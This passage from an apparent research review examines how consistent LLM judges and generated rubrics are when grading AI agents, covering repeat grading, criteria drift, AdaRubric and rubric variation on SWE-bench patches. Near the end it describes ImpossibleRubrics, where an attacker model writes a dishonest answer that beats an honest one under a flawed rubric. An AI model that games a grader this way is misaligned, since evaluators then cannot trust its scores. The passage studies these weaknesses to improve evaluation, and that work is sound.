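That advice seems too strict. The ICC also falls when an agent fails nearly every question, because its results then vary little between questions, and GPT-4o solved only 6.6% of this level. For pass-or-fail results, two runs on the same question disagree with an average probability of $2\sigma_w^2$. By that measure, GPT-4o's runs disagreed about 9% of the time and GPT-5's about 19%, even though GPT-5 had the higher ICC.

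Following the advice would also mean dismissing GPT-5's lead on FRAMES, where it answered 77.3% of questions correctly and GPT-4o with search answered 63.5%. GPT-5's ICC was lower, at 0.496 against 0.735 for GPT-4o. But after 64 runs, chance variation between runs accounts for only about half a point in either accuracy figure. The main remaining uncertainty is whether 50 questions represent the benchmark.

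ICC estimates settled after 8 to 16 runs per question on GAIA's two easier levels and after about 32 on the hardest. With only two runs, GPT-4o's ICC on the hardest level was 0.428 instead of 0.304. The 9 and 36 runs above differ from these numbers because they are for detecting a difference between two agents. When the total number of runs is fixed, adding questions improves an estimate of average accuracy more than adding repeats. In one example by Mustahsan and colleagues, running 100 questions four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running 10 questions 40 times each.

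The study used a language model to judge whether each answer matched the reference, but did not check whether the model would give the same verdict if it judged the same answer again. Some of the variation the study attributes to agents may therefore come from the judge.

### Grading the same output again

Grading saved outputs again excludes variation from the agent. In repeat gradings by Raghavendra and colleagues, 2% of the criteria written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 9% of those written by Qwen3-32B, the weaker model, received mixed verdicts. The researchers credit the low rates to instructions that each criterion be self-contained and check one thing. The difference between the two models is plausible but not firmly established, because a gap at least this large would occur about 6% of the time even if their criteria were equally stable.

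Sonnet 4.5 wrote more than 20 criteria per task. Even if only 2% of them are unstable, independently of one another, about a third of its rubrics contain at least one criterion whose verdict can change on regrading.

Scores for long reports vary more visibly. In *RubricAtlas*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a fixed set of 8,160 yes-or-no checks for financial research reports and graded reports from ten agents from 0 to 100. When they graded 100 of the reports again, the standard deviation was 4.1 points per report. They calculate that it would be 0.42 for an agent's average over 98 tasks. The second round also used shorter wording for some criteria, so the standard deviation per report from repetition alone is probably below 4.1.

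The figure of 0.42 assumes that errors on different reports are independent, but another of their results casts doubt on that. When they regraded 30 unchanged reports with the same judge at temperature zero, the average score fell by 2.5 points. Independent errors of the size they estimated would typically move that average by about one point, so some of the errors may have been correlated. A shift shared across reports cancels when an evaluator compares agents graded in the same round, but not when the scores come from different rounds. The top two agents in the main results were 2.0 points apart, so grading them in different rounds could have reversed their order.

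System averages can still be very steady. In *MiroEval*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026) had a GPT judge grade four research agents' reports on 30 tasks three times. The overall scores had standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.6 points, and the ranking was the same every time. Neighboring systems were at least 1.4 points apart in every run, so this noise was unlikely to reorder them. The factuality scores varied more. One system got 73.7, 70.0 and 72.7, probably because the judge ran new web searches to check each claim. *MiroEval* normally generates a rubric for each task, and the description of this test doesn't specify whether the three runs shared one.

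Neither *MiroEval* nor Wang and colleagues reran the agents for these tests, so their figures cover only variation in grading. A full rerun would add the agents' own variation.

### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical verdicts

An evaluator may not know which temperature the judge uses. *Necessary but Not Sufficient* (Tamba, 2026) examines aisev, an open-source safety evaluation tool from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The tool calls its judge without specifying a temperature, so the provider applies its default of 1.0. Across 20 identical runs, verdicts on items near the pass mark disagreed up to about 50% of the time.

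Setting the temperature to zero reduced verdict changes but did not eliminate them. One or two of seven borderline items still changed verdict, even when Tamba restricted the model to its single top-ranked token at each step. Seven items chosen for being borderline are enough to show that verdicts can change under these conditions, but not how often they would in a typical evaluation. Some models also don't offer the temperature setting, which Anthropic has dropped for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

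The reason is how computers add numbers. A language model calculates a score for every possible next token, and at temperature zero it picks the token with the highest score. Each score takes many additions to calculate, and the computer rounds as it goes, so the order of the additions can affect the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1000 + 4, it rounds the result to 1000, then adds the other 4 and gets 1000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010.

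The order can depend on the hardware and on how the provider batches requests. The resulting differences are tiny and usually harmless, but if two tokens have almost the same score, they can change which one scores higher. The model then bases everything that follows on a different token, as in the two Django runs. A judge that writes out its reasoning before the verdict gives this more chances to happen.

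*Safer or Luckier?* (2025) reports that some models judging which of two answers is safer changed their votes between runs at temperature zero. The paper notes that a changed vote may simply mean the judge rates the two answers about equally safe, and it recommends repeating the judgments and averaging them.

That recommendation is sensible because a low temperature can hide how close a call is. A judge that passes an output in 55% of runs at temperature 1.0 might pass it nearly every time at zero, so the evaluator would see a consistent verdict and not know it was close.

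Averaging repeated scores also preserves information that single scores lose. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) had a judge score 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The standard deviation of a response's five scores averaged 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1.0. Yet the rank correlation between the average scores and the responses' known levels stayed at about 0.88. The ranking was fairly easy because the responses came from only three widely spaced levels.

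### The same file in a different form

How judges receive the work can also make them less consistent. In *RubricCraft*, Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues (2026) graded spreadsheets that agents had produced for business tasks. An Excel file can store a formula with its last computed value, but these files contained no computed values. A person who opens such a file in Excel sees a total, but a judge that reads the file directly may find only `=SUM(B2:D2)` and have to calculate the total itself or assess the formula without it.

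Hasanbeig and colleagues graded the same workbooks three times against the same rubrics, and 16.5% of the verdicts changed. They then had Excel recalculate every workbook and graded them three more times. The share of changed verdicts fell by roughly half, although the rubrics, the judge and the agents' formulas stayed the same.

The verdicts also became more accurate after recalculation. Among 105 workbooks in which fewer than 80% of the required cells matched the reference solution, the judge passed 43% to 52% when it read the original files and 29.5% to 35.2% after recalculation. These rates somewhat overstate the judge's errors because some of the reference solutions were wrong. An evaluation report that gives the rubric and the judge model but not how the judge received the files omits a detail that can change the results.

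### How high stability and frequent flips can both be right

The results range from almost perfect agreement to coin tosses, but the studies repeated different things.

| Study | Unit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raghavendra and colleagues | One criterion, five gradings | 2% or 9% received mixed verdicts |
| Tamba | One borderline item, 20 gradings | Up to about 50% disagreement |
| Hasanbeig and colleagues | One workbook, three gradings | 16.5% of verdicts changed, about half that after recalculation |
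| Wang and colleagues | One report | Standard deviation of 4.1 points out of 100 |
| *MiroEval* | One system's average over 30 tasks, three gradings | Standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.6 points |

Averages over many tasks are steadier than single verdicts, and so are summary measures of inconsistency. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested one small model at five temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9, and the model's score for inconsistency in choosing between two answers stayed between 0.123 and 0.133. Such a score can stay steady even if the judge is inconsistent about different pairs each time.

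How often a verdict flips depends just as much on how far the output's average score is from the pass mark. Suppose a judge's scores for any one output have a standard deviation of 0.02, and the pass mark is 0.80. An output that averages 0.81 passes about 69% of the time, so two gradings disagree about 43% of the time. An output that averages 0.90 practically always passes. A study will therefore report more flips if it samples more borderline outputs, even if the judge is equally noisy on all of them.

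The flip rate also depends on the number of gradings, so it means little without that number. If a judge gives the less common verdict on a criterion 10% of the time, two gradings have an 18% chance of disagreeing. The chance of at least one disagreement is 41% in five gradings and 88% in 20.

How much grades vary between repeat runs also depends on the task. Checking whether a short patch edits a particular file leaves less room for interpretation than checking whether a long report explains what could erode a company's advantage. A baseline from one kind of task may not apply to another, so an evaluator who wants to measure the effect of a new rubric should first regrade some of the same saved outputs with the old rubric.

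Repetition alone can't reveal an error that recurs every time, such as a requirement missing from the rubric. The judge that read the original workbooks passed about half of the wrong ones in each of three gradings, and Hasanbeig and colleagues found the problem only when they compared the verdicts with reference solutions and changed the form of the files. Runs made close together also won't show the effect of later changes the provider makes to the judge.

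## Why evaluators adapt their criteria: studies with human experts

After reading some outputs, evaluators often notice that a rubric leaves something out. Adding the missing criterion can bring the scores closer to what people care about, but it also changes the test, so scores from before and after may not be comparable.

### How reading outputs changes the criteria

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Parreira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine people who build products on language models write checks for one small task. GPT-3.5 had picked out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets and written a sentence describing each one. The participants had up to 40 minutes to decide what counted as a good answer and thought aloud as they worked.

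They used a tool called EvalGen, in which GPT-4 proposes pass-or-fail criteria based on the task's prompt, and the user can edit, delete or add to them. GPT-4 then writes several candidate checks for each criterion, either as Python code or as instructions to a judge. While the candidates run, the user marks outputs as good or bad, and for each criterion EvalGen keeps the check that agrees best with those marks.

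Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two of them required the extracted items to be proper nouns. At first they failed any output that included an item that wasn't one, but after reading more outputs they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. Shankar and colleagues use the term "criteria drift" for this change in people's grading criteria as they read outputs. One participant, who was unsure whether "Nike" was acceptable if the tweet contained only "#Nike", said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

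People can mean different things by the same criterion, even when the wording is identical. Every participant in Shankar and colleagues' EvalGen study had a criterion against hashtags. One meant that "#Nike" shouldn't lead to any entry for Nike, while another only wanted the symbol removed. EvalGen gave both the same check for the character "#", which matched only the second person's grades. Asked whether the final checks matched their grades, participants gave answers from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale, with a median of 4.

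The study is good evidence that drift happens to experienced developers, but it can't show how common drift is. The nine participants had answered a Twitter post about this problem, and each took part in a single session. Shankar and colleagues also didn't count how many grades would have changed under the revised criteria.

The researchers doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because participants were adjusting them to the behavior of the outputs. This argument is stronger for an agent that keeps changing than for a fixed set of outputs, where evaluators will eventually stop seeing new behavior.

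### Keep the old criteria or regrade

Suppose a developer grades 50 outputs from one agent, requiring every extracted item to be a proper noun. The developer then relaxes the criterion to "most items" and grades 50 outputs from a second agent. Each agent produced 30 outputs with only proper nouns, 10 in which two of the three items were proper nouns, and 10 with none. The first agent's pass rate is 60% and the second's is 80%, although their work is equally good.

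If the developer had kept the original criterion, both agents would have scored 60%. The comparison would have been fair, but based on a standard the developer no longer believed in. One participant in Shankar and colleagues' study made this choice twice, marking an output as bad only to be consistent with earlier grades.

The other option is to regrade the first 50 outputs under the new criterion. This makes the scores comparable and keeps the better standard, but the developer has to regrade after every revision. The developer can reduce this regrading by finishing the revisions on a trial set and then locking the rubric, though the locked rubric may not cover a failure that first appears later.

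### What people add that a model leaves out

Shankar and colleagues also tested whether human involvement produces better checks. They compared EvalGen with SPADE, a fully automated system that generates its own criteria. In a set of 100 product descriptions, 49 were bad. SPADE's nine checks caught 49% of the bad descriptions and EvalGen's four checks caught 73%, while both sets wrongly failed 39% of the good ones. On 84 summaries of medical calls, both systems caught a third of the bad outputs, but EvalGen used three checks and SPADE used five. The researchers chose EvalGen's criteria and graded the outputs themselves, which probably favored EvalGen.

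People can write some useful criteria before they see any outputs. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) had five dietitians, five mathematics teachers, ten lay users and five language models write criteria for tasks in nutrition or teaching. Each wrote one set after reading the prompt and revised it after seeing three outputs. The experts put much of their professional knowledge into the first set. For a question about breakfast cereal, one dietitian required less than 20% of the recommended daily value for added sugar and at least 10% for fiber and protein. GPT-4o's criterion required the answer to assess the added sugars in detail but gave no limit.

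The study confirmed criteria drift but also found that the groups' criteria became more alike in the second round, because everyone was writing about features of the same outputs. Szymanski and colleagues warn that such criteria can overfit to flawed outputs. For example, if all three answers leave out a drug interaction, an evaluator may not think to require that answers mention it. This is a reason to have experts write criteria both before and after they see outputs.

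The study used models from 2024 or earlier and gave them minimal instructions, so current generators may write less generic criteria. The researchers didn't score any outputs with the criteria they collected, so we don't know how much the differences would have affected the results.

### How AdaRubric writes a rubric and scores a trajectory

*AdaRubric* (Ding, 2026) uses a model instead of an expert to adapt the criteria to the task. The method scores an agent's trajectory, which is the record of the thought, action and result at each step.

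First, a model reads the task description and works out what success requires. It groups the requirements into dimensions, five by default, and gives each a weight. It also describes five scoring levels for each dimension, where 1 means broken, 3 acceptable and 5 exemplary. For SWE-bench, the dimensions were issue understanding, repository navigation, code correctness, test coverage and patch minimality.

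The software then checks that the dimension names differ enough from one another, that the weights add up to 1 and that every level has a description. If a rubric fails, the model tries once more, and if that fails too, the software uses a template for that domain. These checks concern the rubric's form, so a well-formed rubric that leaves out an important requirement would pass.

Next, a judge scores every step on every dimension. It returns a score from 1 to 5 and a confidence from 0 to 1. The confidence is low if the step has little to do with the dimension. A typical trajectory on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, has about eight steps, so scoring it takes about 40 calls to the judge.

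The last stage combines the scores. Writing $s_{kj}$ for the score of step $k$ on dimension $j$ and $c_{kj}$ for the confidence, the default method calculates

$$\bar{s}_j = \frac{\sum_k v_k\, c_{kj}\, s_{kj}}{\sum_k v_k} \qquad\qquad S = \sum_j w_j\, \bar{s}_j$$

where $v_k$ gives later steps more influence and $w_j$ is the weight of the dimension.

This formula can lower an agent's score for taking a step that had little to do with the dimension being scored. If a trajectory has two steps with equal $v_k$, both scored 5, with confidences of 1 and 0.2, the dimension's score is $(5+1)/2 = 3$. An appendix to the paper divides by the sum of the confidences instead, which gives $(5+1)/1.2 = 5$. A team that reimplements AdaRubric would have to check the released code to find out which version produced the published results.

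AdaRubric saves one rubric for each type of task and reuses it. In the SWE-bench test, it used one rubric for all 300 trajectories, so the rubric was adapted to the benchmark and not to each bug.

### What AdaRubric's correlations measure

Three people rated 300 pairs of trajectories from each of three benchmarks, and Ding calculated how closely each method's results correlated with their ratings. In direct judging, GPT-4o graded each trajectory without a rubric.

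| Method | WebArena | ToolBench | AgentBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judging | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| AdaRubric, default averaging | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| AdaRubric, with filter | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

The comparison in the last row, which Ding emphasizes, is hard to interpret because of the filter, which removes any trajectory that scores too low on even one dimension. On WebArena, the filter kept only 61.5% of the pairs, and Ding doesn't report how direct judging does on those pairs. Without the filter, AdaRubric's correlation on WebArena was 0.71 in one of Ding's comparisons and 0.75 in another.

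AdaRubric also calls the judge many more times than direct judging does. Ding therefore ran a baseline with the same number of calls but a generic rubric of helpfulness, fluency and safety, and it reached 0.68. The advantage from adapting the rubric may be between 0.03 and 0.07 on WebArena, much less than the 0.15 in the headline comparison. In a separate test, a fixed generic rubric reached 0.51 and a fixed template for web tasks 0.65. The two generic setups differ by 0.17, so details of the judging other than the rubric seem to matter a lot.

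Adaptation probably still helps. Five experts rated the completeness of rubrics for 60 tasks on a five-point scale, giving generated rubrics 4.1, expert-designed ones 4.5 and the generic one 1.6. The generated rubrics sometimes left out specialized concerns, such as how an agent deals with a CAPTCHA. Ding also inspected 50 cases in which AdaRubric's scores differed greatly from the human raters' scores. In 32% of them, AdaRubric gave too much credit for partial progress on a task that counts only if the agent finishes it. In another 28%, it missed an unwritten convention, such as a website's date format.

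To measure reliability, Ding ran the evaluation three times and calculated Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. With the filter, alpha was 0.85 on WebArena and 0.82 on ToolBench, compared with 0.69 and 0.66 for direct judging. Ding recommends deploying the method when alpha is at least 0.80. But AdaRubric reuses saved rubrics, and Ding doesn't mention writing new ones for these runs, so the coefficients most likely measure how repeatable the judging is when the rubric is fixed.

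A small pilot comes closer to testing the generator. When Ding altered 30 task descriptions, the correlation with human ratings fell by 0.04 to 0.06. The drop is modest, but it is about as large as the advantage over the baseline with the same number of calls. Correlation measures overall agreement, so individual trajectories' scores may have changed much more.

### When a model elaborates an expert's criteria

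Adapting a rubric can also make it worse. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 101 requests for research reports, with 2,593 grading criteria. For each request, one person drafted the criteria, a second reviewed them and a third made final adjustments. The writers had strong technical backgrounds but weren't necessarily specialists in the subject of the request. Nine annotators graded 303 reports from three research agents, and the researchers compared these grades with a judge's.

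The researchers then told a language model to rewrite each criterion in one sentence of about 100 words, keeping all the original content, clarifying vague terms, and adding examples, boundary conditions and any missing information. The table gives the agreement between the judge and the annotators as a macro F1 score, which combines precision and recall for each verdict and averages the results. A judge guessing at random between two verdicts would score about 0.5.

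| Agent | Examples removed | Original criteria | Elaborated by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.696 | 0.724 | 0.508 |
| Gemini | 0.733 | 0.760 | 0.564 |
| OpenAI | 0.709 | 0.721 | 0.528 |

The short examples that people had written into the criteria raised agreement slightly. The model's elaborations lowered it by about 0.20, which left the judge little better than chance.

Sharma and colleagues suspect that the rewriting changed the meaning and emphasis of the criteria. For example, the original criterion might be "mentions side effects of the treatment", and the longer version might add that the report should say how common they are, who is most at risk and when to see a doctor. A report that only lists three side effects satisfies the original, but a judge could reasonably fail it on the longer version.

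In that case, the judge may have applied the longer criteria correctly. The drop shows that a judge using the rewritten rubric no longer measures what the annotators measured. It doesn't prove that the judge made more mistakes, because Sharma and colleagues don't report having people regrade the reports under the elaborated criteria. The result also comes from one set of rewriting instructions, and a model told to add nothing to the requirements might cause a much smaller drop.

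### Editing answers to pass a generated rubric

A developer who uses a generated rubric to improve an agent hopes that a higher score means better work by an expert's standard. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 105 questions from HealthBench. Three models wrote a rubric for each question. GPT-5.6-Terra answered the questions and then edited its answers, with as few changes as possible, to satisfy every criterion in a generated rubric. A judge graded the answers on the physicians' rubric before and after the edits.

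They measure the gain as the net number of expert criteria that changed from failed to passed, divided by the number that the original answer failed. If an answer failed ten expert criteria and the edit fixed two but broke one, the gain would be 10%.

Answers with a perfect score on rubrics written by Opus-5 met 11% of the expert criteria they had failed before, but still failed the rest. For rubrics written by Qwen3.8-27B and Deepseek-V4-Flash, the gain was not significantly different from zero. Opus-5's rubrics did significantly better than Qwen3.8-27B's, but their lead over Deepseek-V4-Flash's could be due to chance.

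By contrast, when the researchers had the answers edited to fail the generated rubrics, the answers failed 55% to 70% of the expert criteria they had previously passed. Generated rubrics may therefore help detect when a system has become worse, even if higher scores on them are poor evidence that it has improved.

Some of this asymmetry comes from the size of the edits. The edits that made answers fail cut them to 42% of their original length on average, and an answer that loses more than half its text will fail criteria on almost any rubric. But Skalnes and colleagues found the same pattern with smaller edits that targeted one criterion at a time. Of the edits that made an answer pass a generated criterion, 82% to 87% didn't make it pass any more expert criteria. Of the edits that made an answer fail a generated criterion, only 47% to 57% didn't make it fail any more expert criteria.

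More common measures didn't reveal the asymmetry. The generated rubrics overlapped moderately in meaning with the expert ones, and their scores correlated moderately with the expert scores. The measure of overlap also depended heavily on how the researchers defined a match, ranging from about 0.5 to 0.1.

### Good agreement on average, different scores each time

Studies of rubric generators usually report average agreement with experts. *GenRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared how generated and expert rubrics ranked eight answers to each of 700 questions. The average rank correlation was 0.28 to 0.43 for general-purpose models and 0.46 for a generator trained in the study to write rubrics. Among the three answers that the expert rubric scored highest, no generator's correlation exceeded 0.21, so the generated rubrics were much better at separating good answers from bad ones than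 at ranking the good ones.

Chen, Li and colleagues describe separately generated rubrics for one question as noisy and partial views of what the question requires. But when they had several generations for a question, they averaged the agreement over them, which hides any differences between the generations.

Such an average can hide a lot. In a small constructed example, four agents each submit one output for the same task, and a generator writes three rubrics.

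| Output | Expert score | First rubric | Second rubric | Third rubric | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The generator's average scores match the expert's exactly. The correlations with the expert scores are 0.88, 0.80 and 0.98, all higher than AdaRubric's best. But output 2 ranks first under the first rubric, third under the second and second under the third. With a pass mark of 0.80, output 2 passes under one rubric and fails under the other two.

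High correlations are possible because the differences between outputs are large compared with the differences between rubrics. If a generated rubric's score equals the expert score plus an independent random deviation, the expected correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sigma_p}{\sqrt{\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_R^2}}$$

where $\sigma_p$ is the standard deviation of expert scores across outputs and $\sigma_R$ is that of the deviation due to the rubric. With an assumed $\sigma_p$ of 0.25 and the earlier figure of 0.08 for $\sigma_R$, the correlation is 0.95. Rubric differences of that size can still reverse the order of two agents that are close together. Neither AdaRubric's reliability test nor the interventional-transfer study reported separate scores from several rubrics that one generator wrote for the same task, so neither measured $\sigma_R$.

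The expert rubrics are also largely untested. Skalnes and colleagues and Chen, Li and colleagues treat one expert rubric per question as the standard, although criteria drift suggests that the same experts might have written a different one after reading more answers. Neither study had a second group of experts independently write rubrics and score the same answers with them, so we can't tell whether a rank correlation of 0.43 is poor or about as high as two experts would reach with each other.

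## Experiments that write a new rubric for the same task

Researchers can measure how much a score depends on the generated rubric by having the generator write several rubrics for the same task and grading the same outputs with each. Gerek and colleagues did this for coding agents. They also regraded the agents' patches with an unchanged rubric, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the rubric from noise in the judge.

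### Three rubrics for each of 100 tasks

The generator was Claude Sonnet 4.6, working as an agent with up to 50 steps per task. It had a copy of the project without the version history, so it couldn't look up the official fix there. Its instructions allowed only criteria that a judge could check from the bug report and the patch, and that any correct solution could satisfy.

Gerek and colleagues wrote a first version of these instructions by hand, used an optimization program called GEPA to propose revisions, and kept the best of 16 candidates. They compared the candidates using patches with known test results. On a patch that passed the tests, a candidate earned full marks if its rubric gave the patch a score of 1.0. On a patch that failed, it earned full marks for any score below 1.0, so 0.2 and 0.9 were equally good. The process therefore rewarded rubrics for separating working patches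 from broken ones, but not for assigning consistent partial scores.

The researchers chose a sample of 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified before calling the judge. It included all 44 tasks from Sphinx, a documentation tool, and 56 drawn at random from the other projects. For each task they took the official fix and three patches submitted by public systems: the one with the lowest score, the one with the highest and one from the middle. The judge, GPT-5.4 with no reasoning effort, graded each of these 400 patches five times on a fixed rubric. The generator also wrote three independent rubrics for each task, and the judge graded the task's four patches five times on each.

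### Regrading with the same rubric

With a fixed rubric, the five scores for each patch had an average standard deviation of 0.0200. The judge gave 275 of the 400 patches the same score every time, so the standard deviation for the other 125 must have averaged about 0.064. Scores varied most for patches in the middle of the scale. Among the submitted patches, the standard deviation averaged 0.034 for those that had originally scored between 0.4 and 0.6, and 0.012 for those that had scored 0.8 or above.

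The judge's five verdicts disagreed for 4.8% of patch-criterion pairs, which is between the 2% and 9% that Raghavendra and colleagues found for criteria from two generators.

A single judge error can affect several criteria at once. In the Django task about permissions on uploaded files, twelve systems made effectively the same change to one line of the settings, and four of the nine criteria depended only on that line. The judge passed all four criteria for five of the patches and failed all four for the other seven. These criteria were worth 11 of the rubric's 21 points, so one misreading could lower a score by 0.52.

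Turning on reasoning at medium effort made the judge's scores less repeatable. The average standard deviation rose to 0.030 and the share of criteria with mixed verdicts rose to 6.9%, while the judge generated about ten times as much text. For 107 of the 400 patches, the average score over five gradings differed by more than 0.10 between the two settings, far more than noise in those averages would explain. Two teams could therefore use the same rubric and judge model and still report different scores because their reasoning settings differed. Gerek and colleagues kept reasoning off because that was more repeatable and cheaper, but they did not test which setting gives more accurate verdicts.

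### Grading with a new rubric

New rubrics moved the scores much more than either kind of regrading.

| | Same rubric, no reasoning | Same rubric, medium reasoning | New rubric, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average standard deviation of a patch's score | 0.0200 | 0.030 | 0.0814 |
| Rank agreement within a task (Kendall's tau) | 0.960 | 0.923 | 0.732 to 0.750 |
| Tasks that kept the exact order of the four patches | 63 of 100 | 57 of 100 | 33 to 37 of 100 |

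Gerek and colleagues calculated the figure of 0.0814 by averaging each patch's five scores on each rubric and taking the standard deviation of the three averages. They then averaged over the patches in a task and over the tasks. The result is about four times the within-rubric figure. Hardly any of it comes from the judge's noise, because each score average covers five gradings. A standard deviation from three values tends to be lower than one from five, so the true ratio is probably a little higher than four.

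The researchers also graded all 1,451 labeled submissions for these tasks once on each rubric. The same patch's score differed by about 0.11 on average between two rubrics. This is larger than 0.0814 mainly because it is the distance between two scores rather than the distance of each score from their average.

Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and -1 if one is the reverse of the other. Four patches form six pairs, and if there are no ties, each pair that changes order lowers tau by one third. A tau of 0.960 means about 2% of pairs change order, and a tau of 0.74 means about 13% do. The counts in the last row of the table understate the contrast, because the patches in the 63 tasks kept their order in all five gradings, while those in the 33 to 37 tasks only had to keep it between two rubrics.

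Some of the drop in tau may come from how the researchers chose the patches. They picked the lowest, middle and highest by original score. If the fixed rubric produced those scores, the patches were bound to be well separated on it, and their order would be easy to reproduce. On a new rubric, they could be closer together. The size of this effect is hard to estimate. Across all the submissions, with no selection by score, tau between rubrics was even lower, at 0.669 to 0.677, but the researchers did not regrade all of those submissions on a fixed rubric for comparison.

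The change in order also shows that the rubrics favored different patches, rather than differing only in leniency. That source of error remains when two agents share a rubric.

A quick look at the rubrics would not have revealed the problem, because the three sets averaged 10.42, 10.47 and 10.44 criteria per task and divided the weight among the four kinds of criteria almost identically, with average shares that differed by at most 0.005. *RubricRM* (2026), which generates rubrics for judging images, compared the text of five rubrics for each instruction. Their dimensions had a similarity of 0.763 for image generation and 0.800 for image editing, and their weights differed by about 0.10. Rubrics for different instructions of the same type were less alike, with similarities of 0.597 and 0.651. The generator thus adapted its rubrics to the instruction while remaining fairly consistent, but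 the analysis didn't measure how much the remaining differences changed the scores.

Another Django task shows how much a score can depend on a few criteria. The bug report asked that a table's default sort order no longer affect how the database groups results. A patch from a system called Gru also removed the effect of sort orders that the user requests explicitly. The tests didn't check for this, so the patch passed, but it violated one of the rubric's criteria. It scored 0.083 on the rubric, against 0.958 for the official fix.

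That score penalizes the patch for more than its real defect. Two criteria, worth 6 of the 24 points, describe how the official fix works rather than something the task requires. Gerek and colleagues also think that three other criteria the judge marked as failed could defensibly be marked as passed. With the first two criteria removed and the other three passed, the patch would score 9/18, or 0.50, which still penalizes the real defect.

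### Why averages hold while individual tasks move

The same rubrics look much more reliable when judged by how well they separate working patches from broken ones. Gerek and colleagues measure this with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For one task, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patch that passed the tests scores higher on the rubric than a randomly chosen one that failed, with ties counting as half. Perfect separation gives 1, and random scores give 0.5 on average.

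AUROC could be computed only for the 77 of 100 tasks that had at least one patch of each kind. The average AUROCs over these tasks were 0.842, 0.842 and 0.818 for the three sets of rubrics, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance. But the correlations between the sets' AUROCs on individual tasks were only 0.58 to 0.74, so one set could separate the patches well on a task where another did poorly.

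A constructed example with two tasks shows how both can be true.

| Task | Rubric | Scores of passing patches | Scores of failing patches | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | 0.9, 0.6 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.75 |
| 1 | Second | 0.8, 0.9 | 0.5, 0.4 | 1.00 |
| 2 | First | 0.9, 0.8 | 0.6, 0.4 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Second | 0.9, 0.5 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.75 |

The average is 0.875 for both sets of rubrics because the gain on the first task cancels the loss on the second. On the first task, the two passing patches also swap places, but this doesn't affect AUROC, which only compares passing patches with failing ones.

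In the real data, the gap between the two groups also helps. Over the full benchmark, passing patches average 0.836 and failing ones 0.513. A change of 0.11 in either score often won't reverse a pair that far apart, but it can easily reorder two passing patches. The way the generator's instructions were selected probably contributes too, because it rewarded this separation.

The published confidence interval for the full benchmark implies that AUROC has a standard deviation of about 0.21 across tasks. Together with the correlations between rubric sets, this gives a rough estimate of 0.18 for the standard deviation of the change in one task's AUROC from one set to another. Averaging over 77 tasks reduces that to about 0.02, so the drop from 0.842 to 0.818 is not unusual.

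An earlier comparison on the 44 Sphinx tasks found similar stability when rubric length changed. Three rules for choosing it produced rubrics with an average of 10.4, 12.3 and 22.8 criteria, and their average AUROCs were 0.751, 0.754 and 0.754. This is good evidence that average separation doesn't depend much on rubric length for small Python fixes, but it doesn't show that the longer rubrics ranked the patches on each task in the same order as the shorter ones.

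### Why raw scores need a shared rubric

Gerek and colleagues compare raw scores only among patches that share a rubric, and their results support this rule. If an agent produced identical patches in two runs and a team graded the second with a newly written rubric, the two scores would typically differ by about 0.11. The team could easily mistake that difference for a change in the agent.

Pass rates can be even more sensitive to the rubric. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) graded reports known to be correct with two checklists. With six checks written by hand, 95.8% of the reports passed, but with twelve generated checks, only 4.2% did. Every flawed report failed both checklists. Across three judge models, pass rates ranged only from 95.8% to 100% on the first checklist and from 0% to 4.2% on the second. Nearly every generated check that failed a correct report required something outside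 the report's assignment, such as a recommendation to disable anonymous access. The criteria can therefore matter far more than the judge, but because the experiment compared human criteria with generated ones, it doesn't measure how much two rubrics from the same generator would differ.

Rubrics written by people also vary. In a small check for *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three annotators independently wrote rubrics for ten assignments and graded the same answers. The rubrics had 10.7 criteria on average, and two rubrics for the same assignment differed in length by an average of 3.6 criteria. On one case, the annotators' scores ranged from 0% to 100%. Each annotator graded with their own rubric, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement came from the criteria rather than the grading. Still, we shouldn't assume that a single expert rubric is free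 of the variation found in generated ones.

### When a new rubric changes whether an attack succeeds

*ImpossibleRubrics* measures how often a dishonest answer can beat an honest one on a generated rubric. Each test case, which the paper calls an environment, has a question that demands an answer and a small set of documents that cannot support it. One question asks for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, but the documents contain no such number.

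The generator writes a rubric from the question and the documents. A second model, the attacker, reads the rubric and writes an answer meant to score as high as possible. A judge grades this answer and a fixed honest one. An oracle model checks whether the attacker's answer violates a list of honesty requirements. The rubric counts as exploited if the attacker's answer violates those requirements and scores at least as high as the honest one. One rubric for the ivermectin question gave full credit on one criterion for answering 0.0%, as if missing evidence proved that the drug had no effect. The attacker gave that answer and scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

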